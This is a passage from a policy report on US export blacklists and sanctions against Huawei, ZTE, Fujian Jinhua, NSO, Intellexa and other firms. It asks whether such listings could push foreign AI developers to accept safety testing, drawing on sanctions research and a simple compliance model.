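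Huawei's serious losses followed a separate decision in 2020, when the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to the company. From mid-September, TSMC could no longer make the chips that Huawei designed for its phones. In November, Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, so that the brand could buy parts again. Revenue at Huawei's consumer device division, which includes phones, fell by half in 2021, partly because of that sale.

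| Year | Huawei's revenue, billion yuan | Main event |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | BIS lists Huawei in May |
| 2020 | 891.4 | TSMC stops supplying chips in September |
| 2021 | 636.8 | First full year without TSMC and Honor |
| 2022 | 642.3 | Revenue stabilises |
| 2023 | 704.2 | Phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip |
| 2024 | 862.1 | Revenue passes its 2019 level |
| 2025 | More than 880, according to its chairman | |

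Huawei's revenue took five years to return to its earlier level. It had grown by 19% in 2019, so the company almost certainly missed out on a great deal of growth.

Huawei found replacements by spending heavily. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards over three years. Huawei spent about 180 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, a fifth of its revenue. Few AI laboratories could afford a comparable effort. Zhipu's research budget for 2025 was less than a fiftieth of Huawei's for 2024.

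Between November 2020 and April 2021, American officials still approved licences for suppliers to sell Huawei goods worth $61 billion, although suppliers don't always ship everything a licence permits. The Commerce Department revoked some of the remaining licences in May 2024, after Huawei released a laptop with an Intel processor designed for AI.

Huawei may also have obtained supplies indirectly. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a component made by TSMC. TSMC traced a matching design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, accusing it in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) of furthering Beijing's goal of making advanced chips at home. The Center for Strategic and International Studies,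 a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million of the components before shipments stopped. So the domestic chips that Zhipu says it used may contain components made in Taiwan by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei.

BIS listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023 and added six of its subsidiaries in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, some of those subsidiaries had been used to get around the first listing.

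Huawei announced its first Ascend training chip, a rival to Nvidia's, in 2018, before BIS listed the company. But Chinese companies had much less reason to buy Ascend chips while they could get Nvidia's. Together, the restrictions on Huawei and on Nvidia's exports meant that Huawei needed to find Chinese factories and had a large group of customers with few alternatives.

Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, admitted in 2021 that she had misled a bank about Iran, as part of a deal that let her leave Canada. The company pleaded not guilty and accepted no monitors. The clearest effect on anyone's conduct was in Britain, which decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply part of its 5G network, then reversed the decision in July because the new American chip rule made Huawei's equipment harder to trust.

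### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company with one factory, costing more than $5 billion, where it planned to make DRAM, the memory chip found in most computers. It had no other business. UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, was developing the production process for Jinhua, and the American company Micron accused both of stealing its designs.

BIS listed Jinhua on 29 October 2018, saying that its chips threatened the survival of American suppliers to the military. Engineers from American equipment makers, including Applied Materials and Lam Research, left the site within days. UMC also suspended its work. The machines already in the building were of limited use without the people and parts to install, adjust and repair them. Jinhua had not begun mass production, and the project stalled.

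Jinhua couldn't do what Huawei did. Huawei had phones to sell, a stock of chips, and enough income from its other products to pay for years of redesign. Jinhua would have had to replace several kinds of specialised machine at once, before making its first sale, and Chinese toolmakers didn't offer a full set of alternatives.

The case is probably the best example of a listing that constrained its target, but it didn't stop the Chinese memory industry. CXMT, a company in Hefei that BIS hadn't listed, kept its access to foreign equipment and became China's leading DRAM maker. Listing one careless AI laboratory could have the same result if the laboratory's staff and customers move to a competitor.

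UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but in February 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors hadn't proved their case. By then the listing had disrupted Jinhua's business for more than five years. The acquittal didn't remove the company from the Entity List, which has a lower standard of proof. Listing a small AI developer for safety reasons on the same standard could destroy it before anyone knew whether the suspicion was right.

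### ZTE

The one clear success in changing a company's behaviour involved a denial order, a harsher measure than the Entity List. A denial order is a penalty for breaking export rules. It bars the company from transactions involving American goods, software or technology, and bars others from supplying or servicing such things for it. Suppliers to a listed company can apply for a licence with some hope of getting it, but under a denial order applying is usually pointless.

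ZTE, a maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. It also promised to discipline the employees responsible. BIS discovered that ZTE had paid 35 of them their full bonuses and lied about it. On 15 April 2018, BIS activated a seven-year denial order that it had suspended under the 2017 deal.

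ZTE bought many of its phone processors from Qualcomm and its software from Google, and its network equipment also contained American parts. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased. A few days later, President Trump said he was working with President Xi to get the company back into business.

In June ZTE accepted the following terms:

- a $1 billion fine, with another $400 million held in escrow
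- a new board and new senior management within 30 days
- a compliance team, chosen by the Commerce Department and paid for by ZTE, inside the company for ten years
- a new ten-year denial order, suspended unless ZTE broke the rules again

The Commerce Department lifted its ban on ZTE on 13 July 2018. ZTE's revenue fell by 21% that year, and it lost 7 billion yuan after making a profit of 4.6 billion the year before. It returned to profit in 2019. ZTE replaced very few of the American suppliers it had lost, because it accepted the department's terms before it had time to find others.

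The ban on ZTE worked for several reasons. ZTE had no substitute for the American parts and would have gone out of business within months. The government asked for things the company could deliver in a few weeks, such as money and resignations. ZTE had already admitted the offence, so the facts were not in dispute. President Trump also wanted a deal, so ZTE could trust the offer to lift the ban. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but the final law left the settlement in place.

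The suspended order kept some pressure on ZTE afterwards, because BIS could shut the company down if it cheated again, without building a new case from the beginning. A safety regulator could use a similar arrangement, suspending a listing while a developer accepted outside auditors and restoring it if the developer turned them away. The Entity List procedure has no such arrangement, although BIS could try to write one into a developer's entry.

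ZTE is also the strongest evidence that a large Chinese company with state-owned shareholders will admit American-appointed monitors. But those monitors checked whether ZTE's exports complied with American law. They didn't judge whether its products were safe or ask it to stop developing one. An AI laboratory would be giving up more, since safety auditors might need to see its unreleased models and could recommend that it halt a training run.

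It would also be hard to find an AI developer as dependent as ZTE was. Zhipu kept working after its listing, and Chinese laboratories can now fall back on Huawei's chips and open-weight models. Chinese officials learned from the ZTE case, so the next Chinese company to face such an order would probably have larger stockpiles and more domestic suppliers.

### What studies of many firms find

Individual cases can mislead because people remember the companies that collapsed and the ones that recovered. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors, covers a much larger group. It matches American export restrictions on Chinese companies with supply-chain records, and compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers were restricted with unaffected suppliers.

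The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the rest of the market would predict, a loss in market value of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. They also borrowed less from banks, became less profitable and employed fewer people. The sample is mostly large companies with traded shares. The fall in share prices reflects what investors expected, so the suppliers' eventual losses may have been larger or smaller.

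The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that Washington hadn't restricted, as well as the ones it had. Crosignani and his co-authors found no evidence that the suppliers replaced those customers with ones in the United States or friendly countries. If BIS listed one Chinese laboratory for refusing safety tests, a more careful Chinese laboratory might also lose some of its suppliers, which would reduce its incentive to be careful.

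The study is mainly about the American side, and evidence on innovation in China is less direct. In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated in each field. Greater separation was associated with more Chinese patents, but with lower productivity and market value among Chinese firms. This would fit a company like Huawei, which had to invent replacements for things it used to buy. However, the measure covers whole fields of technology and doesn't isolate the effect of listing a company. A patent count can also rise because firms file more patents of little value.

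Neither study can establish how listing affects AI developers, because too few have been listed for long and chip restrictions also affect their unlisted competitors.

### The cases by aim

The five cases suggest that a company's dependence on foreign suppliers matters more than the type of list. They also suggest that a company changes its conduct only when the US government tells it what to do and is willing to lift the penalty. Only ZTE's case met both conditions.

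| Firm and measure | Coerce | Constrain | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: Entity List, 2025 | No visible change; BIS set no terms | Limited so far; it kept training, perhaps with less computing | Warned AI firms about military work, but not about safety |
| SenseTime: Entity List, 2019; securities ban, 2021 | No clear change | Weak; the share sale was about two weeks late | Publicly tied the firm to abuses in Xinjiang |
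| Huawei: Entity List, 2019; foreign chip rule, 2020 | No monitors or settlement | Strong for about three years, then fading | Strong; Britain reversed its 5G decision |
| Fujian Jinhua: Entity List, 2018 | Hardly tested; the project stalled first | Very strong on the firm, weak on the Chinese industry | Warned partners such as UMC about copying American designs |
| ZTE: denial order, 2018 | Strong; fines, new management and monitors | Very strong, but for only three months | Strong; it also showed Beijing the danger of relying on American parts |

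## The spyware makers: software firms sanctioned for their conduct

All five of those companies were Chinese, so what they did is hard to separate from the US rivalry with China. Commercial spyware makers are a cleaner test. They sell governments software that can secretly read the messages on a phone, follow its location and record through its microphone. BIS put two Israeli makers, NSO Group and Candiru, on the Entity List in November 2021, and in 2024 the Treasury blocked people and companies behind a third maker, Intellexa. The listing contributed to NSO's default on its debts, but neither NSO nor Intellexa stopped selling spyware.

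### Why BIS listed NSO and Candiru

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the two companies for selling spyware to governments that had used it to "maliciously target" journalists, activists, officials and others. According to its *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021), the tools also helped authoritarian governments pursue dissidents abroad. NSO says its software helps governments prevent crime and terrorism. BIS did not accuse Israel, whose defence ministry licenses spyware exports.

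The same notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), added a Russian and a Singaporean company for trafficking in cyber exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into it. BIS said the two companies threatened "individuals and organizations worldwide" but did not cite misuse by any particular kind of customer. License applications for exports to all four companies face a presumption of denial.

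The exploit ground is closer to what a safety listing would need, because it lets officials act on the danger of the product itself. The case against NSO rested on harm that its customers had already done, so it would fit an AI developer only after someone had misused its model. But an exploit is made to break into computers, while a large AI model mostly does harmless work, so even under the exploit ground officials would need evidence about what the particular model can do.

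American politicians still want to list companies for their conduct. According to the technology blog Techdirt, lawmakers asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in September 2026 to list Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had accused of hacking executives, politicians and military officials for hire.

### NSO's money

NSO was in financial trouble before BIS listed it. A management buyout had valued it at about $1 billion in 2019 and left it with around $500 million of debt. Bloomberg (2021) reports that its cash flow turned negative in 2020 because revenue fell and it paid shareholders. By June 2021 it had $29 million in unrestricted cash and had used up its $30 million credit line. Less than three weeks after the listing, the rating agency Moody's cut NSO's rating to eight levels below investment grade. Globes' *Moody's* (2021) reports that the agency expected the American restrictions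 to slow sales, but also said NSO's difficulties had been getting worse for a year.

A person with knowledge of the company told Bloomberg for *NSO Group burned up most of its cash* (2021) that NSO had also chosen to cut off at least seven customers since 2019, and that their contracts were worth a combined $80 million to $100 million a year. Scandals over Pegasus, NSO's phone-hacking tool, probably explain the cutoffs better than the listing does, since most of that period came before the listing.

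Besides cutting off American goods, the listing made NSO much riskier to lend to, work for or buy. The Media Line's *Israel's NSO Group at Risk of Defaulting on Debt of $500 Million* reports that Isaac Benbenisti, NSO's choice for its next chief executive, resigned that month before he had started. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris held talks about buying NSO's hacking technology but dropped them after the White House objected. NSO laid off about 100 people that year. It defaulted on its $500 million debt, and in 2023 creditors including Credit Suisse foreclosed on its parent company, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*.

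More recent figures come from the lawsuit WhatsApp filed against NSO in 2019 over the infection of about 1,400 users' devices. NSO had to disclose its accounts at the damages trial in 2025. *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* gives losses of $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, when NSO had $5.1 million in the bank. It was spending around $10 million a month, mostly on salaries. Given those costs and the relatively small losses, NSO was probably still taking in more than $100 million a year.

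Three years on the Entity List had left NSO poor, but it kept looking for new ways into people's phones. According to AllMind, it still had 350 to 380 employees, and its research spending rose from $52 million in 2023 to $59 million in 2024.

The lawsuit may constrain NSO more than the listing has. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, as Kovacs (2025) reports in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. That order forbids the conduct itself, which an Entity List designation can't do. WhatsApp could ask for it because NSO had attacked an American company's service, but no American company would have a similar claim against a developer that trains a dangerous model on its own chips abroad.

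### Trying to get off the list

NSO spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbyists between 2020 and 2024, more than it had in the bank at the end of that period. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that NSO failed to get a meeting with President Biden's national security adviser. It also tried to have its listing discussed when Biden met the Israeli prime minister in July 2022. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, its lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with the Secretary of State but did not get one.

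President Trump's return to office didn't solve NSO's problem either. In May 2025 National Security Council officials turned NSO's lobbyists away, saying that the company had not been open about why it wanted to meet. Approaches to Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law, and direct approaches from Prime Minister Netanyahu's office also failed.

A group of American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds then took over NSO, and in November 2025 the company announced that David Friedman, Trump's former ambassador to Israel, would be its chairman. The chief executive stepped down in early 2026, and Omri Lavie, the former majority owner, also left. NSO was still on the Entity List in March 2026.

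The new owners may not need the committee's vote, because the Entity List covers only foreign companies and, as Panagiotopoulos points out, NSO might escape its effects by becoming an American one. For a safety regulator this would be a fairly good result, since American companies have to obey American courts and inspectors. But Friedman wants to sell Pegasus to American police forces, so although the sale changed who runs NSO, it is much less clear that it changed the product. A Chinese AI laboratory would have trouble doing the same, because Beijing could refuse to let the laboratory's technology leave the country.

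Candiru has escaped its listing in a similar way. In 2025 Integrity Partners, an investment firm with American founders, reportedly bought its business for about $30 million and moved it into a new company. The 2021 entry already gave seven other names for Candiru, but a new company with new owners would need a new entry. In August 2025, researchers at the security firm Recorded Future reported that some systems linked to Candiru's spyware were still active.

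### Sanctions on people

Intellexa is harder to list than NSO because it is a marketing name for a changing group of companies. Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded it in 2019 to sell spyware called Predator. In July 2023, BIS listed four of the companies, in Greece, Ireland, North Macedonia and Hungary, but Dilian and his colleagues could still set up others.

In March 2024 the Treasury blocked the four companies, another Irish one, Dilian himself, and Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies who had rented offices for the group. Axios' *Treasury sanctions Intellexa spyware consortium in unprecedented move* (2024) cites a senior official as saying this was the first time the Treasury had sanctioned a spyware organisation. In September the Treasury added five more people and a British Virgin Islands company that it accused of enabling tens of millions of dollars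 of transactions, according to the journalists' network ICIJ. One of the five was a Cyprus specialist in registering companies.

A sanction on a person is harder to evade by changing company names. If Dilian starts a new firm and owns at least half, OFAC's 50% rule blocks it from its first day. A bank that sees his name on an account application will probably refuse it, wherever the company is registered.

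The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) cites an existing executive order on malicious cyber activity, so the sanctions needed no new law or emergency declaration. The order covers, among other things, large-scale theft of personal data for gain. Officials said customers had used Predator, the consortium's spyware, against Americans, including government officials and journalists. The order wouldn't cover training a model without safety tests, because that involves no theft.

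In February 2024 the State Department also announced that it would refuse visas to people who misuse commercial spyware or profit from its misuse, and to their close relatives. It had applied the policy to thirteen people by that autumn, according to Piracy Monitor's *Predator spyware perpetrators blocked, sanctioned by US Treasury Department*. A visa ban doesn't freeze money or require published evidence. The department didn't publish the thirteen names, so the bans may have worried people in the industry, but banks and investors couldn't use them to identify anyone in particular.

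### Predator after the sanctions

In September 2024, six months after the first sanctions, Recorded Future reported that Predator's infrastructure, the servers its customers use to infect and control phones, had returned. Late in 2025, Google's threat researchers found that Intellexa had got around the restrictions and kept selling, as Dnews' *Bloomberg* reports.

A few weeks later, on 30 December 2025, the Treasury lifted its sanctions on Hamou and two of the people it had added in September 2024, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz. Dilian stayed on the list. The Treasury published no explanation, but an unnamed official told Reuters that the three had petitioned for removal and had each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium", according to *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025).

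If the official is right, the sanctions did what the Treasury wanted. In 2024 it said that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, not to punish, and that their power depends partly on its willingness to remove people from the list. Three people leaving a spyware business and getting their bank accounts back would show others that changing their behaviour can get sanctions lifted. But nobody outside the government can check whether the three left. MeriTalk's *Treasury Removes Sanctions on Spyware-Linked Executives* quotes John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, asking when they had stepped away and what they did for a living now.

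On 10 December 2025, Senate committee staff from both parties asked for a briefing on Intellexa's evasion of sanctions. The Treasury removed the three people from the sanctions list without giving that briefing. Five Democratic senators demanded the reasons for the removals in February 2026, but they were in the minority and couldn't compel an answer.

Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment for inspecting internet traffic, is a clearer case of a company coming off a list after reforming. BIS listed it in February 2024 because Egypt's government had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. The Record reports that BIS removed it in October, after Sandvine had worked with the U.S. government to address the concerns. By then Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24. All the agencies on the committee must have agreed to the removal, so the unanimity rule doesn't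 make removal impossible. An AI developer could learn more from this case than from the Intellexa removals, because Sandvine's concessions were public and anyone could check them.

### Was it a success?

The best argument that the measures worked is that NSO, the industry's most notorious company, lost its lenders, owners and independence within about four years, at almost no cost to the American economy. The listing must also have hurt NSO, because the company tried so hard to get off the list. Sandvine changed its business in eight months.

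I think the listings and sanctions weakened particular companies but did not reduce the supply of spyware. They explain only part of the damage to NSO, because its debts, the WhatsApp lawsuit and years of press investigations would have hurt it anyway.

The spyware market is also much larger than the few companies Washington has penalised. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 companies, investors and people connected to the market in 42 countries. The Atlantic Council points out that vendors open subsidiaries abroad when one country tightens its rules, and that their founders and staff turn up at new companies. Jim Lewis, a Washington cyber expert, told The Record that putting NSO out of business would be like plugging one hole in a boat with ten.

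The evidence on investors is mixed. When BIS listed NSO, Scott-Railton predicted a "dramatic chilling effect on investors", as quoted by BNN Bloomberg. The responses of lenders and L3Harris support his prediction, and in May 2024 the American investment firm Paladin and eight others pledged not to invest in spyware. But that December a Florida private equity firm bought Paragon, another Israeli spyware maker, and a year later Americans owned NSO. The listing seems to have deterred investors for a while and lowered NSO's price for those who expected a friendlier government.

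### What carries over to AI developers

The legal basis for the spyware listings is the part of the precedent that best applies to AI developers. BIS listed companies in a friendly country for what they built and sold, and the listings have stayed in place through a change of president. A government could use the same reasoning against a French or Canadian AI developer without claiming that the developer worked for a foreign army.

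Lewis's objection is also weaker for AI. A few dozen skilled people can rebuild a spyware company under another name, but the staff of a blacklisted laboratory would need thousands of chips to train another large model. Open weights are the exception, since anyone with a copy can continue developing the model.

Sanctions on named people could still apply to a founder who moves a training project to a new company. Visa bans might matter more to AI researchers than to spyware executives, because many of the researchers studied in the United States or go to conferences there. The bans would work best on the few people who decide whether a laboratory accepts safety tests. A ban on ordinary researchers would punish people who can't change that decision, and might discourage them from telling outsiders about dangerous work. Chinese authorities have reportedly told some leading AI researchers to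 avoid travelling to the United States, so a ban would affect them less.

Investors would put much less pressure on AI developers than on spyware makers. NSO failed over a debt of about $500 million. Zhipu set out to raise eight times as much in its July 2026 share sale, while on the Entity List.

NSO and Intellexa also depended on sales to foreign governments, many of which care what Washington thinks of them. An AI laboratory with a large home market can survive losing its foreign customers.

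The biggest difference is that the spyware makers were mostly in countries friendly to the United States. Within weeks of the NSO listing, Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, according to Israeli press reports. Intellexa's companies were mostly in the European Union, where journalists and a parliamentary committee were already investigating the industry. Even so, campaigners complained that the EU had imposed no sanctions of its own and that some member states had given Intellexa contracts and export licences. China would be far less likely than Israel to tighten its rules in response to a US blacklisting, and research on sanctions generally finds that they work better against friendly countries than against rivals.

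## Why state backing weakens the pressure, and when it does not

When the US government lists a foreign AI developer, the developer can lose chips, customers and investors, but its own government may replace some of them. That government may also shield the developer from being listed, or forbid it to accept the safety tests that the US government wants. Most research on sanctions is about governments, so it is a better guide to how the Chinese government would respond than to how a developer would.

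### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, 2007) examined 204 uses of sanctions that began between 1914 and 2000 and judged 70 of them (34%) at least partly successful. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the scores was 9 or more, so a partly achieved goal with a modest contribution from sanctions was enough.

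The success rate was 51% for modest demands, such as releasing a political prisoner, and about 30% for major changes of policy. Asking a laboratory to let outsiders test one model might count as modest, but requiring China to regulate all its large training runs and admit foreign inspectors would be a major change of policy.

Past relations also made a large difference. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms, and in 19% where they had been hostile. Of the nine successes against hostile countries, seven also involved military force or the threat of it. The United States has also become less successful when acting alone. Figures published by Cato Unbound, which extend the record to 2014, imply that it succeeded in 10 of 19 attempts before 1970 but only 11 of 54 afterwards.

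Even the 34% may be far too high. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through the 40 successes in an earlier edition of the study, which covered 115 cases, and accepted only five. Of the other 35, he concluded that:

- force, or the threat of it, had settled 18
- the target had made no meaningful concession in eight
- six were trade disputes
- the evidence was unclear in three

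For example, the study counted India's 1948 sanctions on Hyderabad as a success, although Indian troops conquered the territory in four days. It also counted American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a success, although Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising not to. An AI laboratory could break a promise about training in the same way, and the violation would be harder to detect.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed Pape's recount, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of their disagreement is about which cases to include and when to credit sanctions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions alone can make a government change its political behaviour, so he gave them no credit where force was a better explanation. That is the right test for a safety listing, since nobody is proposing to use force against China over AI training.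 But he also left out trade disputes, and a dispute over how a company tests its products is closer to a trade dispute than to a war, so his count is probably too pessimistic for narrow demands on companies.

A third study separates the aims of sanctions. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 researchers and officials, examined 63 episodes of United Nations sanctions on particular people, organisations or sectors. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, gives an average success rate of 22%. The rate was 10% for coercing a target and 27% for constraining or signalling, according to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*

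The difference between 10% and 27% is a reason to expect more from a listing meant to slow a developer than from one meant to change its mind. The rates don't transfer well to AI developers, though. Most of the episodes concerned armed conflicts, and the UN almost always combined its sanctions with diplomacy and often with military force. An American listing of a Chinese laboratory would also have less international support. But a laboratory may be easier to constrain than a militia, because it needs thousands of advanced chips from very few suppliers, while rifles are available from almost anyone.

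In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions*, Djankov and Su (2024) found in 30 years of data that sanctions on countries were effective only when their goal was well measured. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets comply more often with narrow demands, such as handing over suspects, than with vague ones. "Let this auditor test your next model before release" is therefore a better demand than "adopt equivalent safety rules".

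### Why allies give in more often

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, explains that allies and rivals respond differently to sanctions because they expect different levels of future conflict. A government that gives in loses what the other side demanded and also looks easier to push around next time. The second loss is small between allies, who expect few serious disputes, but between rivals it can outweigh the economic damage from sanctions.

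Drezner contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. Iraq lost about half its national income under UN sanctions but didn't leave Kuwait until an American-led army drove it out. Israel, an American ally, wanted $10 billion in loan guarantees, which Washington withheld over new settlements in the occupied territories. A new Israeli government agreed in 1992 to stop building them.

He calls this a paradox because governments are most willing to sanction rivals, who are least likely to give in. A French laboratory threatened with a listing might accept outside tests, and the French government might encourage it to. A Chinese laboratory might also be willing, but the Chinese government would worry that admitting American auditors to one data centre would lead to demands for access to others.

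The success rates leave out threats that succeeded without being carried out. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, and finds strong support for this in data on economic and regulatory demands. A safety rule is a regulatory demand, so this finding is the most encouraging evidence for using a listing to coerce a developer. It also suggests that the best time to bargain is before BIS publishes the entry.

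But a warning also gives the developer time to prepare. Biersteker and van Bergeijk point out that targets who expect sanctions stockpile goods and look for other suppliers. DeepSeek has had months to prepare while its listing has been approved but unpublished, and Washington isn't getting the main benefit of a threat because it hasn't publicly told the company what to do to avoid being listed.

### When a developer would comply

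A simple condition shows how state support changes the choice. A developer facing a threat complies if

p(1 − s)L > C

where *p* is the chance that the government will list it if it refuses, *L* is what the listing would cost it, *s* is the share of that loss its own state would make good, and *C* is the cost of complying. *C* includes the price of audits, the delay to new models, any secrets the developer has to reveal, and any punishment from its own government for cooperating.

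A hypothetical laboratory would lose $2 billion if listed, has a 50% chance of being listed, and would have to spend $0.6 billion to comply. Without state support, refusing has an expected cost of 0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion, so the laboratory complies. If the state covers 80% of the loss, the expected cost falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.2 billion, and the laboratory refuses.

Making the threat more credible wouldn't help in the second case, because refusing would cost the laboratory only $0.4 billion even if it were certain to be listed. At the original 50% chance of listing, Washington would have to threaten a loss of more than $6 billion to make the laboratory comply. In this example, the state could cover as little as 40% of the loss, rather than 80%, and still remove the laboratory's reason to comply.

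For a developer already on the list, the chance *r* that compliance would get it removed replaces *p*, and *L* becomes what the developer would regain. The table uses the same invented laboratory, with the same $0.6 billion compliance cost.

| Situation | Chance | State's share of the loss | Expected gain from complying, before costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened, no state help | p = 0.5 | 0 | $1 billion | Complies |
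| Threatened, strong state help | p = 0.5 | 0.8 | $0.2 billion | Refuses |
| Listed, no state help, fair chance of removal | r = 0.4 | 0 | $0.8 billion | Complies |
| Listed, no state help, poor chance of removal | r = 0.1 | 0 | $0.2 billion | Refuses |
| Listed, strong state help, fair chance of removal | r = 0.4 | 0.8 | $0.16 billion | Refuses |

A poor chance of removal from the Entity List discourages compliance as much as generous state support does. Because removal requires a unanimous vote, a listing over safety rules could fail to make a developer comply even if its government gave it no support.

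The condition assumes that a developer that complies won't be listed. If Washington might still list it for another reason, such as military contracts, the benefit of complying depends on how much it reduces the risk of listing. Suppose complying lowers the laboratory's chance of being listed from 50% to 30%. Complying is then worth 0.2 × $2 billion = $0.4 billion, which is less than compliance costs, so the laboratory refuses even without state help.

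State backing can change the other terms too. Beijing can lower *p* by threatening to retaliate, for instance by withholding rare earths, and Washington has already delayed listings to avoid raising tensions. Beijing can also raise *C* by forbidding a laboratory to share information with foreign auditors. Such an order costs the Chinese government almost nothing and could stop a laboratory from complying even if the state paid it no compensation.

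For a Chinese developer that country-wide chip rules already cover, *L* may be small to begin with, unless Washington adds blocking sanctions.

### What money can replace

Chinese governments can replace lost investment fairly easily. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the semiconductor industry, and a separate national fund for AI has about 60 billion yuan. City governments invest as well. In March 2025, two months after BIS listed Zhipu, the company announced funding rounds worth about 1.8 billion yuan, involving state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. That was more than half of what Zhipu spent on research and development that year.

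These investments show that the designation didn't deter state investors. They don't prove that the cities were compensating Zhipu for it, since state funds had backed the company before the designation and cities compete to attract AI companies. Zhipu's later share sales suggest that a popular Chinese laboratory can raise money locally without much government help.

Subsidies for electricity and computing are less generous than they sound. In 2025 several provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, offered to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips, according to the Financial Times. Chinese chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so part of the subsidy only offsets that extra use. Many cities also give companies vouchers towards rented computing, but these have typically been worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most, compared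 with $150 million for Moonshot's cancelled rental in Indonesia.

The state can provide customers too. Many local governments and state-owned companies adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. But anyone can run those models without paying DeepSeek, so wide official use doesn't guarantee it much revenue. Government contracts would also be a poor substitute for MiniMax's foreign subscribers, because MiniMax would have to develop different products.

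Support from Beijing can also hurt a laboratory. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. This year the Chinese government restricted imports of Nvidia H200s that Washington had approved for sale, which left any laboratory that wanted those chips worse off.

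### What money can't replace

Beijing can't replace the advanced chips it has lost access to just by spending more, because Chinese factories can't yet make enough of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, though it may not meet that target. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely, partly because each 910C contains two pieces of silicon that some analysts count separately.

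Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 output would provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. McGuire favours strict export controls, and his estimate leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon. But even if China's total output were several times his estimate for Huawei, it would still be far below Nvidia's.

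Two bottlenecks cause most of the shortage. The Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, so Chinese factories must use older ones that produce fewer working chips. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers have been trying to make enough of their own.

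A national shortage needn't stop a laboratory that Beijing puts first in the queue. A 910C can perform about 780 trillion operations a second. At 30% of that speed for 90 days, one chip performs

780 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 operations.

Reaching the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 55,000 of these Huawei chips, less than a tenth of a year's production if Huawei met its target of 600,000. The rest would have to supply every other laboratory and run models for hundreds of millions of users. So the Chinese government could probably replace the lost computing for one or two favoured developers, but not for all of them.

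The same threat of listing could therefore persuade one laboratory in Beijing to accept the tests but not another. Suppose listing would cost each laboratory $0.4 billion in funding and $1.6 billion worth of computing. The state would replace all the funding for both, but it would replace 80% of the computing for the favoured laboratory and only 20% for the other. Their remaining losses would be $0.32 billion and $1.28 billion. With a 50% chance of being listed, the favoured laboratory expects to lose $0.16 billion by refusing the tests, and the other expects to lose $0.64 billion. If complying costs $0.6 billion, only the second laboratory would accept the tests, and only if the state allows it.

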